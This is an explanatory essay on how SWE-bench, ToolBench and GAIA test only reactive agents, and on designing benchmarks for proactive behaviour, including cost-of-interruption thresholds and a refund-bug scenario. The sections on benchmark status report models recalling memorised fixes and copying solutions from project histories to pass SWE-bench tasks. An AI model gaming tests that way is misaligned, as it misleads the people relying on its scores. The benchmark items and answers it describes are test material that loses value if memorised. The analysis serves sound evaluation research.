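# Why SWE-bench, ToolBench and GAIA do not test proactive behaviour, and how to build a benchmark that does

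## What makes an agent reactive or proactive

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools to read and change its surroundings, for example by opening files, running programs, searching the web or sending messages. A reactive agent starts work only when someone gives it a stated task. A proactive agent decides for itself whether, when and on what to act, beyond what any request states. Most agent tests measure reactive behaviour. SWE-bench, ToolBench and GAIA, three of the best known, give the agent a stated task and score the result.

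Suppose a developer who maintains an online shop tells an agent that the checkout page is failing, and the agent finds and repairs the fault. This is reactive work, however hard the fault was to find. Now suppose the checkout works, but the company that processes the shop's card payments posts a notice that it will withdraw the old version of its API in two weeks. If the agent reads the notice, works out that the checkout depends on the old version and tells the developer, it is acting proactively, because nobody asked it to do this.

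The payment scenario comes from *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026), where the agent should at first say nothing, because the warning appears only in a release note, no test fails, and the developer is busy with an unrelated incident. Later she starts changing the checkout code, a ticket in the team's current work plan turns out to depend on the same interface, the automated tests begin to print warnings, and a chat thread confirms that the team plans to migrate this week. The agent should now notify her and cite that evidence. If she then asks it to handle the routine part of the migration, it should draft the change. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) uses the term "activation problem" for deciding whether to do anything now, when, and in what mode. When a user's request states the task, most of these questions are already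 settled.

A benchmark is a standardised test, which *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as curated data, specific tasks and measures of success fixed in advance. An answer key is the stored correct result for a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a known working output that passes every check a "reference solution", which also proves that the task is solvable. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output against a rubric. It can handle open-ended answers, but its verdicts vary from run to run, so Anthropic advises calibrating it against human graders. The answer key for the failing checkout is simple because the page either works afterwards or it doesn't, while the key for the withdrawal notice has to record the right choice at each moment, including when to say nothing.

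### A working definition

Researchers use "proactive" too loosely for the word to be much use to a benchmark builder. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) lists earlier work that applied it to timing an action, opening a conversation, volunteering information, asking questions and serving anticipated needs. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) counts pursuing a goal autonomously as one kind of proactivity and lists GAIA as a test of it, although a GAIA task begins with a question somebody has already asked.

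The survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, offers a narrower test. They define a proactive intervention relative to the current task specification, meaning whatever the present request or a preset automation rule lays down. Any action other than silence qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- The agent introduces something the specification does not entail, such as a new opportunity to help, a moment to act, a subgoal, a search for information or a commitment to act on the outside world.
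- It had a real alternative, which could be silence or simply finishing the specified task.
- It chose on the basis of beliefs about the user's objective, the surroundings and the consequences.
- Its objective includes a benefit that the user endorses or that serves the shared task.

The agent that raises the withdrawal notice can meet all four. The agent that repairs the failing checkout also makes choices, such as which file to open first and how to word its report, but Tang and colleagues exclude these because they only affect how the agent carries out a request. They also exclude a timer that the user set in advance. It goes off without a prompt, but the user chose both its time and its message. An escalation that a protocol requires doesn't qualify either, because an agent that must page an engineer whenever payments stop cannot choose to stay silent.

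An agent can be proactive while working on a task it was given. A clarifying question may look reactive, but it can be proactive if the agent weighed asking against going ahead on an assumption. An agent that reports, while repairing the checkout, that the same code stores card numbers unencrypted has gone beyond the request, as the definition describes. Long-term memory and elaborate planning do not determine whether an agent is proactive. Tang and colleagues note that a warning about an immediate hazard may need no memory, while a system that searches years of history only after an instruction is still reactive.

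The condition about beliefs is hard to test because a grader can see what an agent did but not why. Varying the evidence partly solves this. For example, a tester can put the same withdrawal notice into a project that never calls the old interface. An agent that responds to consequences should give no warning there, while one that reacts to the word "withdrawn" will give a warning in both projects.

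*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treated silence as a valid answer before this definition appeared. It contrasted an agent that waits for the command to schedule a meeting with one that sees an email proposing a meeting and offers to schedule it. Its agent could also predict that the user wanted nothing, and that prediction counted as correct when the user needed no help.

### Initiative and autonomy

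Autonomy is how much an agent does without supervision once it has started. Initiative is the part of the work the agent starts itself: noticing, choosing what matters, and deciding to speak or act. The shop example shows why Tang and colleagues treat the two as independent.

| | Little autonomy | Much autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Someone stated the task** | Proposes a repair to the checkout and waits for approval | Repairs, tests and releases the checkout alone |
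| **Nobody stated the task** | Tells the developer about the notice and stops | Moves the shop to the new interface unasked and releases it |

Common definitions of an agent tend to emphasise autonomy. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI agent as making plans, adapting through multi-step tasks and interacting with its environment with little or no human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that users often specify the goals in ordinary language. Both definitions fit the upper right cell of the table well. An agent that finishes a day of programming alone is highly autonomous, but this is weak evidence about whether it would have mentioned the notice.

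The lower right cell involves permission as well as judgement. Tang and colleagues make permission a hard limit that no expected benefit can outweigh.

### Three levels

Bui and Evangelopoulos, who work at Google Labs, sort coding agents into three levels of proactivity.

A *reactive* agent (level 1) runs only when the developer starts an interaction. It would mention the withdrawal if she asked whether any outside service was about to change. A *scheduled* agent (level 2) runs at set times or when a predefined event occurs. It might scan the shop's dependencies every Monday and include the notice in a filtered, ranked list of findings, but it does not learn when this developer will tolerate an interruption. A *situation-aware* agent (level 3) watches a continuous stream of events and weighs the benefit of speaking against the disruption it would cause. It can choose to stay silent, and it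 adjusts its later choices to the developer's reactions.

A May 2026 comparison of five deployed coding products and one design placed Cursor Background Agents at level 1, and GitHub Copilot Coding Agent, Google's Jules, Cursor Automations and Anthropic's Claude Code Routines at level 2. Only the design, LangChain Ambient Agents, reached level 3, and it was marked as a conceptual reference architecture. The comparison found no documentation that any of the deployed products had a meaningful interruption cost or treated silence as an explicit action. Cursor Automations earned partial credit for learning from feedback because it has a memory, though the memory's effect on what the developer sees was unclear.

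The comparison relies on public documentation, so it may miss some of what the products can do. It also predates Super-Agent, a prototype that the Chinese company DeepSeek published on October 31, 2026. Super-Agent can monitor developers' group chats and suggest fixes without being asked, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Drops Enhanced Coding Agent With Aim To Rival Anthropic* (2026). 李 (2026), in *DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构*, describes an internal instance that spotted a defect in a chat and submitted a fix although nobody had addressed the agent. One of the stated design aims is for the agent to stay quiet when it has nothing to add. Monitoring and staying quiet are two marks of level 3. The experiments 李 reports measured completion time and computing cost on synthetic workloads, so they don't show how well the prototype judges when to intervene.

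Level 2 does not fit neatly into Tang and colleagues' definition of proactivity. A reminder with a fixed time and message is not proactive by that definition. A Monday scan that chooses which one of forty findings deserves the developer's attention might be, because the schedule determines when the agent runs but not what it raises, if anything. A benchmark should therefore record what the trigger left for the agent to decide, which matters much more than whether the agent ran on a schedule.

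### When an interruption is worth its cost

The idea of weighing the benefit of helping against the interruption it causes goes back to Horvitz's 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His test system, LookOut, read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in a draft appointment without asking.

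Horvitz distinguishes four outcomes. The user either has the need in question or doesn't, and in each case the system either acts or holds back. Give each outcome a value. Let B be what acting gains over silence when the need is real, C what acting loses compared with silence when it is not, and p the probability that the need is real. The expected gain from acting is then pB − (1 − p)C. It is zero at the break-even probability

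p* = C / (B + C),

and the system should act only when p is higher than that.

Suppose a useful warning saves the developer at the shop 30 minutes and a needless one wastes 10. The agent should then warn her only if it estimates the chance of a real problem to be above 10/(30 + 10), or 25%. At 40%, a warning saves 12 minutes on average and wastes 6, so the agent should warn her. At 20%, it saves 6 and wastes 8, so the agent should stay silent.

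The threshold depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task. If a needless warning wastes 15 minutes, the threshold rises to 15/45, or a third. The threshold can fall when the user is rushed, because missing a need then does more harm. With B at 50 minutes and C back at 10, it drops to about 17%.

The agent can also ask a question, a middle option between silence and a full warning, so it needs two thresholds instead of one. Suppose a one-line question wastes 2 minutes if there is no problem and saves 20 if there is. That is a little less than a full warning saves, because asking adds a delay. The agent should then stay silent below about 9%, ask between 9% and 44%, and give the full warning above 44%.

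An agent that stays silent now can still speak later, which the simple formula omits. Tang and colleagues include this in their version of the rule by counting the value of further observation as part of the value of silence, and it can reverse the answer. For example, if the chance of a real problem is 30%, above the 25% threshold, warning at once gains 2 minutes on average. But if tomorrow's test run will show whether the problem is real, and a warning then would still save 28 minutes, waiting gains 8.4 minutes on average. The agent in the payment scenario has two weeks, so its early silence is easy to defend.

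All of this depends on a decent estimate of p. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a close relative of Horvitz's threshold. Its agent speaks only if the probability that the user will accept help exceeds a level that falls as the need for help becomes more certain. With the shop's figures, that level is 25% when the need is certain and 40% when it is 50% likely. The complete system did well, but in an ablation with uncalibrated estimates of need, a fixed cut-off of 50% reached an F1 score (which penalises both needless and missed interventions) of about 81%, against 70% for the threshold that adjusts to need and 47% for one computed from costs alone. The formula is sound as decision theory, but badly estimated probabilities can make it worse than a fixed cut-off.

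A benchmark's scoring also implies a ratio of B to C, whether or not its builder chose one. If a missed opportunity and a false intervention lose the same number of points, an agent maximises its score by speaking whenever it thinks a real problem is more likely than not. That agent is too quiet for the developer in the example, who would want to hear about any problem that is at least 25% likely.

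## What SWE-bench, ToolBench and GAIA ask for and how they score it

SWE-bench, ToolBench and GAIA all appeared in 2023, and none of their scoring rules penalizes an agent for interrupting someone. They differ mainly in how they check the agent's output. SWE-bench runs software tests on the agent's code, ToolBench uses an LLM judge, and GAIA compares a short answer with a stored one.

### SWE-bench: repairing a reported fault

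*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 problems drawn from 12 popular open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each problem starts from an issue, which is a written report of a fault or a request for a feature. The issue is paired with the pull request that resolved it, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers accepted ("merged"). The issue gives the task, and the pull request provides a worked solution.

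SWE-bench started with about 93,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. (A test is a small program that runs part of the software and checks the output.) Of the 11,407 candidates left, it kept only those with at least one test that failed on the old code and passed with the fix. The filtering also removed candidates whose software would not install, and was meant to remove those whose tests called functions introduced by the fix, because nobody could guess the names of such functions from the issue. Of the 2,294 remaining problems, 850 come from Django, a framework for building websites, and 11 from Flask, a smaller framework.

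One of the problems comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation for Python code. A user reported that a Sphinx extension formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a particular setting was on. The user pointed to the code they suspected and gave examples that reproduced the error.

For a problem like this, the agent receives the text of the issue and the whole project as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the developers' fix or the tests that will grade its work. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average project has 438,000 lines of code. The developers' fix changes about 33 lines on average. The agent has to return a patch, which is a file listing the lines to remove and the lines to add.

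To grade the patch, the evaluator applies it to the old code and runs two groups of tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests, which failed on the old code and passed with the developers' fix, check whether the fault is gone. *Pass-to-pass* tests, which passed both before and after the developers' fix, check whether the agent has broken something that used to work. The agent resolves the problem only if the patch applies cleanly and every test in both groups passes. The benchmark's score, the *resolved rate*, is the percentage of problems resolved. In 60% of the problems, a single fail-to-pass test checks whether the fault is gone, and a median of 51 other tests check for damage.

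Jimenez and colleagues gave the Sphinx problem to SWE-Llama, an open model they had trained for this kind of work. The model found the right function but made it behave as though the setting were always on. The developers' version checked the setting first. SWE-Llama failed the problem because one of the tests generated documentation with the setting off and compared the result with the expected text.

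SWE-bench is a good measure of whether an agent can find the cause of a described fault in a large, unfamiliar program and repair it without damaging the rest. Finding the cause was a large part of the difficulty for early models. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, resolved 1.96% of the problems when a keyword search chose which files to show it. It resolved 4.8% when given exactly the files the developers had edited, and 5.9% when those files were cut down to the lines around the edit. The grading is fair to unusual solutions in principle, because a patch can pass without resembling the developers' fix. The tests do not measure whether the new code is readable or efficient, which Jimenez and colleagues list as a limitation.

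In those first experiments, a model received one long prompt and returned one patch. Current evaluations let the model work as an agent. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a typical setup in which the agent can run commands and edit files, and chooses when to stop. The prompt contains the issue, the available tools, a limit on how much text the agent may process, and an instruction to leave the tests alone. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the project's history after the date of the issue, because that history contains the developers' fix.

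### ToolBench: answering a request with tools from the web

An API is an interface through which one program requests data or services from another. A weather service, for example, may offer one API for today's forecast and another for historical records. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) created ToolBench in *ToolLLM* to train and test language models on using large numbers of APIs. They collected 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and removed those that did not work, responded slowly or returned error messages. This left 16,464 APIs in 49 categories such as sports, finance and weather. These APIs belong to 3,451 tools, since one tool can offer several.

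Qin and colleagues then generated requests to fit the APIs. They sampled a few APIs at a time, usually from related tools, and gave ChatGPT the documentation together with three example sets of requests that people had written. ChatGPT had to write ten new requests that each needed several of the sampled APIs, and list the APIs each request needed. It also had to include the details those APIs would require, inventing a street address or company name if necessary, while trying not to name the APIs. Qin and colleagues discarded any request that relied on an API outside the sample, which left nearly 200,000 requests.

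In one of the hand-written examples, the user is writing a research paper about cows and wants pictures of them made out of text characters. The agent should first look up the available styles, then draw a Jersey, a Holstein and a Guernsey, and finally make the cow say "Moo!" The tool has five APIs. One draws cows and another lists the cow styles, two more do the same for decorative lettering, and the fifth draws equations. The example lists all but the equation API as relevant.

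A test item has the same form. The agent receives the request and the documentation of the sampled APIs, so for the cow request it would see only five of the 16,464 APIs. It calls one, reads the response and decides what to do next, until it submits a final answer or gives up. Qin and colleagues also tried a version in which a search program picked five APIs from the whole collection. ToolLLaMA, the model they had trained on ToolBench, did about as well with these (a pass rate of 67.3%) as with the APIs ChatGPT had written the requests around (66.7%), apparently because many APIs on RapidAPI can stand in for one another.

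ToolBench has no stored answers. The data behind a live API changes from day to day, and there may be endless acceptable ways to serve the same request, so Qin and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge. The first of its two scores is the *pass rate*, the share of requests that the agent handles acceptably. The judge begins by deciding whether the request was solvable with the tools provided. Its verdict then depends on what the agent did:

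| What the agent does | Request judged solvable | Request judged unsolvable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers the request completely | Pass | Pass |
| Tries every API, gets nothing useful and gives up | Pass | Pass |
| Gives up after a few calls | Fail | Pass |

An agent that invents an answer to an unsolvable request fails. The judge gives at least four verdicts on each attempt, and the majority decides. These rules avoid blaming an agent when a service is down, but they also let an agent pass without giving the user anything. If the cow-drawing service stopped responding, an agent that tried all five APIs and then gave up would pass.

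The second score, the *win rate*, compares two attempts at the same request. A pass beats a fail. If both attempts passed or both failed, the judge considers which final answer is more complete and accurate, how well it explains any failure, how far the agent got, how many promising APIs the agent tried and how many calls it wasted. Qin and colleagues compared every system with ChatGPT working through a single chain of calls, so a win rate above 50% means the system did better than this baseline.

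Qin and colleagues checked the judge by having people grade attempts at 300 requests for each of several systems. ChatGPT agreed with the people 87.1% of the time on passes and 80.3% of the time on wins. This is respectable, since they found that human experts often disagreed about which attempt was better, but it doesn't support fine comparisons. ToolLLaMA's pass rate of 66.7% was about two points above ChatGPT's 64.8%, and a judge that disagrees with people on about one attempt in eight could easily produce that gap, unless its errors affected both systems equally.

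ToolBench is good at testing the mechanics of tool use: reading unfamiliar documentation, choosing among the available APIs, filling in their parameters and combining the results. Its test set separates new requests for tools seen in training from requests that involve tools, or whole categories of tools, absent from the training data. Developers can therefore see whether a model has learned to use documentation or only particular services.

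### GAIA: finding one exact answer

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach to grading by giving each of its 466 questions one short, correct answer. The researchers and a team of paid annotators wrote the questions to be simple to understand but tedious to answer. Some questions come with a file. In one published example, the agent gets a spreadsheet of sales at a local fast-food chain and must answer "What were the total sales that the chain made from food (not including drinks)?" in dollars with two decimal places.

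The agent also receives a standard prompt that requires its final answer to be a number, as few words as possible, or a list separated by commas. When Mialon and colleagues gave the spreadsheet question to GPT-4 with a tool for running code, it loaded the file, added up the columns for burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries and ice cream, left out the soda, and answered $89706.00. A short program compares this with the stored answer, 89706.00, after removing formatting differences, which Mialon and colleagues call quasi exact match. An answer that included the soda would score zero, even if the rest of the work was correct.

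The questions fall into three levels of difficulty, based roughly on how many steps and tools the annotators needed:

- Level 1 questions take no more than about five steps and at most one tool. One example asks for the number of patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, as listed on a US government website.
- Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools.
- Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. One begins with a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent must identify the one who appears smaller, find the astronaut group he belonged to, and work out which member of that group spent the least time in space, in minutes, leaving out anyone who never flew.

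Most of the work went into making sure each GAIA question had only one correct answer. After one annotator wrote a question, two others answered it independently, and Mialon and colleagues kept it unchanged only if all three agreed. They kept 68% of the questions this way and repaired or dropped the rest. They estimate that each question took about two hours in total. The human score of 92% is the annotators' success rate during this checking.

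This precision makes some questions rather unnatural. A question may have to specify details that few people would think to mention, such as which year's version of a web page to use or how to round a percentage. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that a real user would ask something vaguer, and that a useful assistant would then cite its sources or rely on the most trustworthy one. They left this out because it is hard to grade. They also do not score how the agent reaches its answer, and no question requires it to post a comment, upload a file or book a meeting on a website.

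Within those limits, GAIA is a clean measure of whether an agent can carry out a long series of steps without a mistake. Agents are unlikely to guess the right answer, and grading costs almost nothing and doesn't depend on a second language model that could make its own errors. Because every question has one verifiable answer, researchers can run it repeatedly to study reliability. Princeton HAL's *GAIA Benchmark*, a public leaderboard for agents, uses 165 of the questions. Princeton HAL also recommends GAIA for measuring whether an agent gives the same answer each time, whether its stated confidence is accurate, and whether rewording a question hurts its performance.

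### Where SWE-bench stands in late 2026

Most results since Claude 2's 1.96% use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI released in August 2024 because some of the original problems were unfair or impossible. Software developers reviewed 1,699 of the originals, three to each problem, and removed those with vague descriptions or unsuitable tests. Most of the remaining problems are fairly small. *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by the testing company Vals AI, lists 455 of the 500 as taking up to an hour. On September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led that leaderboard with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models because the scores are too close to the maximum.

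OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on February 23, announced that the company had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were causing the remaining failures. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers examine each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

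The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accept only one way of writing the fix. In a problem from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A correct solution fails if it gives the function another name or does without it. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out problems of this kind. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, one pull request for SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues, but the agent receives the description of only one, and the tests check all three.

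OpenAI's other reason was contamination, which means that the problems or their solutions were in the models' training data. Both are on public websites that AI developers use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. For the strongest cases, it used a separate model to check that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

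These findings make the latest scores hard to interpret. The audit implies that about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, well above the 5 to 10% error rate Epoch AI had estimated. OpenAI described the flawed problems as extremely difficult or impossible for even the best model or person. If they were all impossible, no model could honestly score above about 84%. Yet Claude Opus 5 solved 485 of the 500 problems, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82.

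Many of the flawed problems may be merely hard, and a strong model can work out what the tests probably require. The models may also remember the answers. OpenAI's audit contains some evidence of this, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these, from Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not requested in the issue, and the model's written reasoning shows it recalling that a later version of Django had added it. OpenAI could not have tested Claude Opus 5, which came out later, so its 97% score remains unexplained. The score is still reasonable evidence that the model can repair most faults of this kind, but it is little evidence of how much better the model is than its rivals.

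In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the company Scale AI. OpenAI then audited this test too and estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of its tasks were broken. It withdrew its recommendation on July 8 and called for new benchmarks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that tasks taken from real software projects had again turned out to be too strict, too vague or misleading. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories, which Epoch AI prevents by deleting those histories.

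### Where ToolBench and GAIA stand

ToolBench became unreliable much sooner because it depended on thousands of services that other people maintained. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, found that only 44.4% of calls to its APIs still succeeded. When they repeated some of the original experiments, every method scored lower than Qin and colleagues had reported. During the work for *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), ToolBench's server was temporarily offline, so the researchers had to use their own RapidAPI accounts, which limited some APIs to five calls a month. They also found that pass rates depended heavily on which version of GPT did the judging.

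The judge was unreliable even when the services worked. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on the same 200 requests with a single chain of calls and with a search method that could back out of dead ends. The number of solvable requests should have been the same for both, but in the first run of each, the judge labelled 168 solvable for the single chain and only 116 for the search. The version of ToolBench they examined counted every unsolvable request as a pass. This gave the search method a pass rate of 50.5%, against 33.0% for the single chain, even though the judge found that it had solved only 17 requests, two fewer than the single chain.

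StableToolBench replaces the live services with a system that tries three sources in turn. It first looks for a stored response to the same call, in a cache that began with about 165,000 responses. If there is none, it tries the real API. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo generates a plausible response from the API's documentation and up to five recorded calls. The system stores the new response so that later agents making the same call get the same reply. Guo and colleagues also had three language models judge in advance which requests were solvable. They kept 765 of the original 1,100 and used GPT-4 Turbo to judge the agents' results.

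This made the scores much more repeatable but the test somewhat less realistic, since an agent may now be dealing with an imitation of a service. Which model ranked higher still depended on the metric. In May 2024, with both models using the search method, GPT-3.5 had a higher average pass rate than GPT-4 Turbo (63.0% against 60.6%), but GPT-4 Turbo had a higher win rate (70.2% against 64.7%), though the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Researchers still use ToolBench for both training data and testing, and *ToolGate* (2026) describes it as widely adopted. A ToolBench score means little unless it is reported with the benchmark version and the name of the judge.

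GAIA has held up better, although the best agents now answer nearly all of its questions correctly. In 2023, GPT-4 with plugins that a person selected for each question answered 15% correctly and got none of the Level 3 questions right. The top entry on the official *GAIA Leaderboard*, submitted by CustomGPT.ai on June 3, 2026, scored 93.4% overall and 87.8% on Level 3. It combined several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which were already far from the newest. Its overall score is slightly above the human score of 92%, but the two are not strictly comparable, because the leaderboard shows a system's best run, while the human score is an average over the annotators who checked the questions.

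Contamination is a concern here too. Mialon and colleagues published the answers to 166 questions and withheld the answers to the other 300. The official leaderboard now accepts results only for those 300, because its maintainers decided that scores on the questions with published answers were no longer informative. Princeton HAL uses 165 questions with published answers, so its GAIA results need more caution. Meta, one of the organisations behind GAIA, has since released a successor, Gaia2, in which the surroundings change while the agent works, according to Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*.

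## Why a good score on them says little about initiative

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) classed SWE-bench, ToolBench and GAIA as benchmarks for reactive systems. The paper, which introduced a test of proactive agents called PROBE, did so in one sentence of an appendix and gave no argument. Others have made similar remarks in passing. Bui and Evangelopoulos noted that SWE-bench and similar benchmarks assume a developer who has already formulated the task. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) listed SWE-bench among tests in which "the user asks, and the model answers".

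These tests start with a task. More importantly for someone reading a leaderboard, two agents could differ completely in initiative and still get the same score.

### What the request settles

Each task starts with a request, so the agent does not have to notice that a problem exists, identify it, decide when to act, or judge whether it may act.

Real issue trackers contain duplicates, misunderstandings and complaints about behaviour that the developers intended. SWE-bench excludes these by design. Jimenez and colleagues kept only issues that an accepted code change had resolved, so the agent can assume that something needs changing. A GAIA agent can likewise assume that its question has an answer. ToolBench is a partial exception, since some of its requests turn out to be impossible and the agent has to discover that. Even then, the agent only has to work out whether the tools can meet the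 user's need, and can take the need itself for granted.

GAIA specifies its problems most fully, down to the year of a web page or the rounding of a percentage. ToolBench requests also include the details the tools require. SWE-bench leaves more open, because an issue usually describes a symptom and the agent must find the cause. This diagnostic work is probably the closest any of the three comes to testing whether an agent notices things. But the agent already knows which symptom it has to explain, and it can test a suspicion by checking whether the suspect code would produce that symptom.

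Timing plays almost no part in these benchmarks. The agent starts when it receives the prompt, and no simulated person is busy with something else. Some GAIA questions contain a date, such as "As of August 2023", but the date only determines which answer is correct.

The agent also receives permission to act along with the task. A SWE-bench agent works on a copy of the project and is told in the prompt to edit it, and a ToolBench agent receives its APIs with the request. The issue barely arises in GAIA, because Mialon and colleagues left out actions that might spam real websites. Testers sometimes set limits, such as Epoch AI's instruction to leave the tests alone, but obeying a stated limit is easier than working out an unstated one.

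In Ferreira's example of the harder case, an agent sees a message from its user's colleague asking the user for something. The request is addressed to the user, and the colleague has no authority over the agent. The agent may remember the request, schedule the work and draft a reply, but the user decides whether to send it. Because the user is in the middle of a conversation, the agent waits for a break before mentioning the request. None of the three benchmarks includes a message like this, where the agent must first work out whether anyone has asked it to do anything.

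Under Horvitz's rule, a request puts p, the probability that the need is real, at or very close to 1, so the harm of a needless intervention has little or no effect on the decision to act. An agent that would interrupt its user over a 1% chance of a problem and one that would wait for 99% certainty will therefore both start work, and they will get equal scores if they are equally good at it.

### What the scoring leaves out

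Suppose an agent shows initiative by repairing another fault it finds nearby while fixing the Sphinx heading. The SWE-bench tests cover only the developers' recorded change, so the extra repair normally doesn't raise the agent's score. It could lower the score, because the whole patch fails if the extra repair breaks anything that the other tests cover.

Human developers often do this kind of extra work. Jimenez and colleagues examined 11 patches by language models and noticed that the models solved only the stated problem, while many of the developers' patches also made structural improvements that would prevent future issues. Claude 2's patches averaged 19.6 lines, compared with 44.1 for the developers' patches to the same problems. The resolved rate does not measure these extra improvements.

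Initiative would have helped, however, on some of the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited. These problems, such as the one from SymPy, had tests for work that the description left out, so an agent that looked for related faults would have had a better chance of passing. OpenAI reasonably treated this as a defect, since the agent had no way to know which extra work would count.

GAIA is stricter still. If the fast-food spreadsheet contained one day's burger sales twice and the annotators had not noticed, an agent that gave the expected total and mentioned the duplicate would score the same as one that missed it, and an agent that corrected the total would score zero. ToolBench's win rate is more favourable to initiative, because the judge prefers richer answers and agents that tried more of the promising APIs. An unrequested addition could therefore help an agent win whether or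 not it was useful, because Qin and colleagues included no criterion for whether the user would want it.

None of the three benchmarks has an item where the agent should leave things alone. Every SWE-bench problem has at least one test that fails on the old code, so an empty patch always fails, as does an empty answer to a GAIA question. ToolBench comes closer, because an agent can pass by refusing or giving up when a request is impossible. This is useful to test, but the user has asked and is waiting for a reply, so the agent is reporting that it failed, not deciding that the user is better off undisturbed. The later StableToolBench is even less informative about this decision, because it removed the requests that its judges considered unsolvable.

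These benchmarks do not penalise an agent for interrupting someone, because there is nobody to interrupt. ToolBench's judge may count repeated API calls against an agent, but a wasted call uses computing time rather than a person's concentration. A developer choosing an agent by these scores alone would have no reason to prefer one that knows when to keep quiet.

### One fault, five versions

Suppose the online shop's refund function paid back an item's list price instead of the price the customer paid, so anyone who used a voucher got back too much. The developers later fixed this and wrote a test for it. That makes it a recorded bug, meaning one whose known fix and tests can serve as an answer key. A tester can present it to an agent in at least five ways, and each leaves something different for the agent to decide.

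| What the agent receives | Does a problem exist? | Which problem? | Act now? | Allowed to act? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A full report | Yes | Stated | Yes | Yes |
| Two named files to check for bugs | Strongly implied | Somewhere in two files | Yes | Yes |
| The whole repository and an order to look for bugs | Implied | Open | Yes | Yes |
| An unrelated task in the same file | Open | Open | Open | Only for the other task |
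| No request | Open | Open | Open | Depends on standing permissions |

With a *full report*, the agent reads that an order cost €40 after a voucher and that the refund was €50. It has to trace the error to the refund function and fix it. This tests diagnosis and repair, as SWE-bench does.

With only the *files named*, the agent has no symptom to explain. It must recognise that the code is wrong, which requires some idea of what a refund is for. *Active-SWE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind. Its agents receive a list of files "pending review", which are exactly the files that the developers' fix changed, so there is always a fault to find. A human reviewer who checks a colleague's recent changes does similar work, but with no guarantee that they contain a fault.

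With the *whole repository*, the agent also has to search. A large project contains many things that look slightly wrong, and the agent must decide where to look and which of them to fix. The search alone makes the task much harder. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a model's success rate fell from 15% with the relevant files to 2.5% with all the source files. But somebody has still asked the agent to look for bugs.

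In the *unrelated task*, the developer asks the agent to translate the shop's refund email into Polish. The agent opens the file containing the refund function to see which amounts appear in the email, and the text it reads includes the faulty line. This tests whether the agent notices the error without being told to look for faults, and what it does next. The best response is probably to finish the translation and mention the fault. Changing the refund calculation unasked would go beyond what the translation request permits, even if the change were correct.

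The tester can check whether the translation is complete, whether the refund code is unchanged and whether the agent's closing message describes the fault. The tester also needs a twin task in which the refund function is correct, to catch agents that always add a warning.

In the *no request* version, the agent has access to the code and the order records, where a €50 refund on a €40 order appears among hundreds of ordinary entries. The agent must decide whether to look at all, connect the entry with the code, judge whether to tell the developer now, and respect the limits of its access. Testing every part of initiative at once makes a failure hard to interpret. An agent that says nothing may have overlooked the entry, misunderstood it, or decided that it could wait.

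It is therefore worth running all five versions on the same fault. If an agent finds the error in the named files but never mentions it during the translation, it probably doesn't lack knowledge of refunds. SWE-bench covers only the full-report version. ToolBench and GAIA do not involve repairing faults, but their requests leave the agent about as little to decide.

### Initiative within a task

An agent working on a SWE-bench problem does many things the issue doesn't mention. For example, it may write a script to reproduce the bug or search for other code that calls the faulty function. These steps look like initiative, so one could argue that SWE-bench tests it.

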